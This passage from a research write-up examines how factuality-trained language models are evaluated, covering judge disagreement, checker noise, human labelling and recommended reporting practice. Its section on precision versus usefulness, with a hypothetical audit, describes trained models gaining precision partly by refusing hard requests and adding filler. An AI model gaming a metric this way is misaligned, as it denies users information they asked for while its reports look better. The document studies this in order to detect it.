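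The main results use $K = 20$ for biographies and $K = 19$ for general requests. With $K = 23$, FactGRPO's one significant gain disappears. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the number of supported claims, which is also easier to interpret in a before-and-after comparison.

The choice of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, because the article supported only about two-fifths as many claims. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. A developer could report a gain or a loss for the same answers depending on which source they used.

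Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels for short answers. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained, so they don't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

Sometimes two judge models give opposite results on whether a trained model improved. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. They also measured coverage, which is how much of a question-specific checklist an answer includes. On one set of biographies, coverage fell from 0.824 to 0.684 when judged by a Gemini model but rose from 0.360 to 0.527 when judged by GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging the two scores hides this disagreement because the average only rises from 0.59 to 0.61.

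A checker gives different results when it runs twice on the same answers. Two VeriScore runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. In the FactAlign tests, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart. A developer should therefore score both models in the same session and compare their answers prompt by prompt.

### Checking the labels by hand

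Two of the paper's authors independently labeled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They read the request, the claim in its context and the retrieved evidence, then decided whether the evidence supported the claim and whether the claim was relevant to the request. If the evidence was inconclusive, they marked the claim "cannot tell", which counted as unsupported.

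They agreed with each other about support on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. As a rough illustration, a measured precision of 0.35 would correspond to

$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57.$$

This assumes that the same error rates apply to the claims on which the annotators disagreed.

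The relevance filter correctly judged 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Nearly half of the removed claims were therefore relevant, so the reported drops in precision are upper limits. If the filter was also correct about 55% of the supported claims it removed, the real drops would be about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general requests.

The sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims for each combination of support and relevance labels. This gives enough examples of the less common combinations, but it means that 84% isn't the checker's accuracy on ordinary output. To estimate that, a developer has to weight the checker's accuracy on each combination by how often that combination occurs in ordinary output.

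Fifty claims per model are also too few to show whether the checker is biased against one model, because an estimate from 50 claims can be off by about 14 percentage points. Godbole and Jia found such a bias on one set of news summaries, where GPT-4-turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 for large ones. Across eight datasets, it was wrong about whether two systems differed significantly in 26% of pairs. It never confidently ranked the worse system higher, so the usual mistake was to miss a real difference or report one that didn't exist.

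### What the missing gains can show

The comparison leaves open whether these methods can work. The test of FactGRPO is the weakest part because the run lasted 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. The model had not learned to earn more reward, so its unchanged precision is little evidence of what the reward does once a model has learned to earn it. Amatya and colleagues accept this and describe the run as a bound on what a tenth of the training achieves, not on what the method can achieve.

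In this run, biography precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while Chen and colleagues reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The baselines differ by about ten points even though both teams started from the same model, probably because the teams used different prompts and scoring setups. This difference is another reason to compare each trained model only with a baseline from the same test.

Reinforcement learning or preference training had little effect in any of the methods. Most of them first train the model to imitate example answers, and the next stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than 3 points. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6% after the imitation stage, so its reward can't have caused most of that loss. Much of the benchmark therefore compares the example answers and their format rather than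 the rewards.

The small adapters are probably less of a problem than the short training. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even with very small adapters.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) gives a rough idea of the uncertainty from evaluation alone. Repeating an evaluation with different random seeds moved scores by about 1.3 points, and a test on all 817 TruthfulQA questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.8 points. One method's gain shrank from 12.0 points on 100 questions to 3.1 on the full set. The comparison of the five methods could therefore easily have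 missed a real improvement of two or three points.

A reward based on VeriScore can also change precision substantially. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such a reward, the share of wrong claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%. But the same model did much worse in general comparisons of answer quality.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time of writing. It supplied missing training data and confirmed that it had lost one configuration file. The other teams seem not to have responded publicly yet. One of the listed differences is that the released FactGRPO code sets the weight for detail to zero, but this matches the main model in the paper by Chen and colleagues.

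### When precision rises and usefulness falls

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, averaged over four test sets. But coverage of the checklists fell from 0.459 to 0.334, and the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7, so the first result alone would make the training look more successful than it was.

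In a hypothetical audit of such a result, a developer sends the same 100 requests for biographies of engineers to a model before and after training. Human readers then compare each pair of responses without knowing which version of the model wrote which.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 96 | 80 |
| Claims per answer | 20 | 15 |
| Supported claims per answer | 12 | 12 |
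| Average precision | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Supported, relevant claims per answer | 10 | 7 |
| Supported, relevant claims per request | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Unsupported claims per request | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Responses that readers preferred | 64 | 36 |

After training, a person who asks for a biography gets 42% fewer relevant, supported facts on average. Five of the 12 supported claims per answer are now filler, up from two, and the model refuses more requests. A report that gave only precision and the number of supported claims per answer would still look good, because precision rises by 20 points and the number of claims stays the same.

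Some of the gain in precision comes from the trained model's refusals. Suppose the original model had an average precision of 0.68 on the 80 requests that both models answered, and 0.20 on the 16 that the trained model refused. Then 12 points of the 20-point gain come from higher precision on the shared requests, and the other 8 come from refusing the hardest requests.

The trained model also makes far fewer unsupported claims. A publisher of reference works might accept the loss of detail for that benefit, but someone using the model to start their research might not. The developer should test whether the original model does as well when prompted to leave out anything doubtful. If it does, the training has no advantage over prompting.

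### What to report

A report on a model trained for factuality should give these results for the models before and after training, on the same prompts:

- **Precision and claim counts.** Give the average number of supported and unsupported claims, both per answer and per request. State how answers without claims count towards precision, and give the result both ways if there are many. If the report uses F1@K, fix $K$ before scoring any model.
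- **Refusals.** Give the share of requests that each model declines, and compare precision on the requests that both answer. Count an answer that admits ignorance and then changes the subject as a refusal.
- **Relevance.** Give the share of supported claims that are filler, and measure how much of the needed information the answers contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that most work on long answers measures precision and much less of it tests for missing facts.
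- **Copying.** If the model writes from a source or retrieved passages, give coverage and density, and report support separately for copied sentences and for those the model wrote itself.
- **A checker that training did not use.** It should differ in method or evidence, not only in the model that runs it. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but both sets followed VeriScore's procedure, so neither claim check would notice filler. If two checkers disagree about the direction of a change, report both results.
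- **A human sample.** Have people label at least 200 claims from each model without knowing which model wrote them. They should also compare some whole answers, because labels on single claims can't show what an answer leaves out.

The developer should calculate a confidence interval for each difference, using paired answers, and repeat the training with at least three random seeds if the budget allows. An interval from a single run doesn't show whether another run would give the same result.
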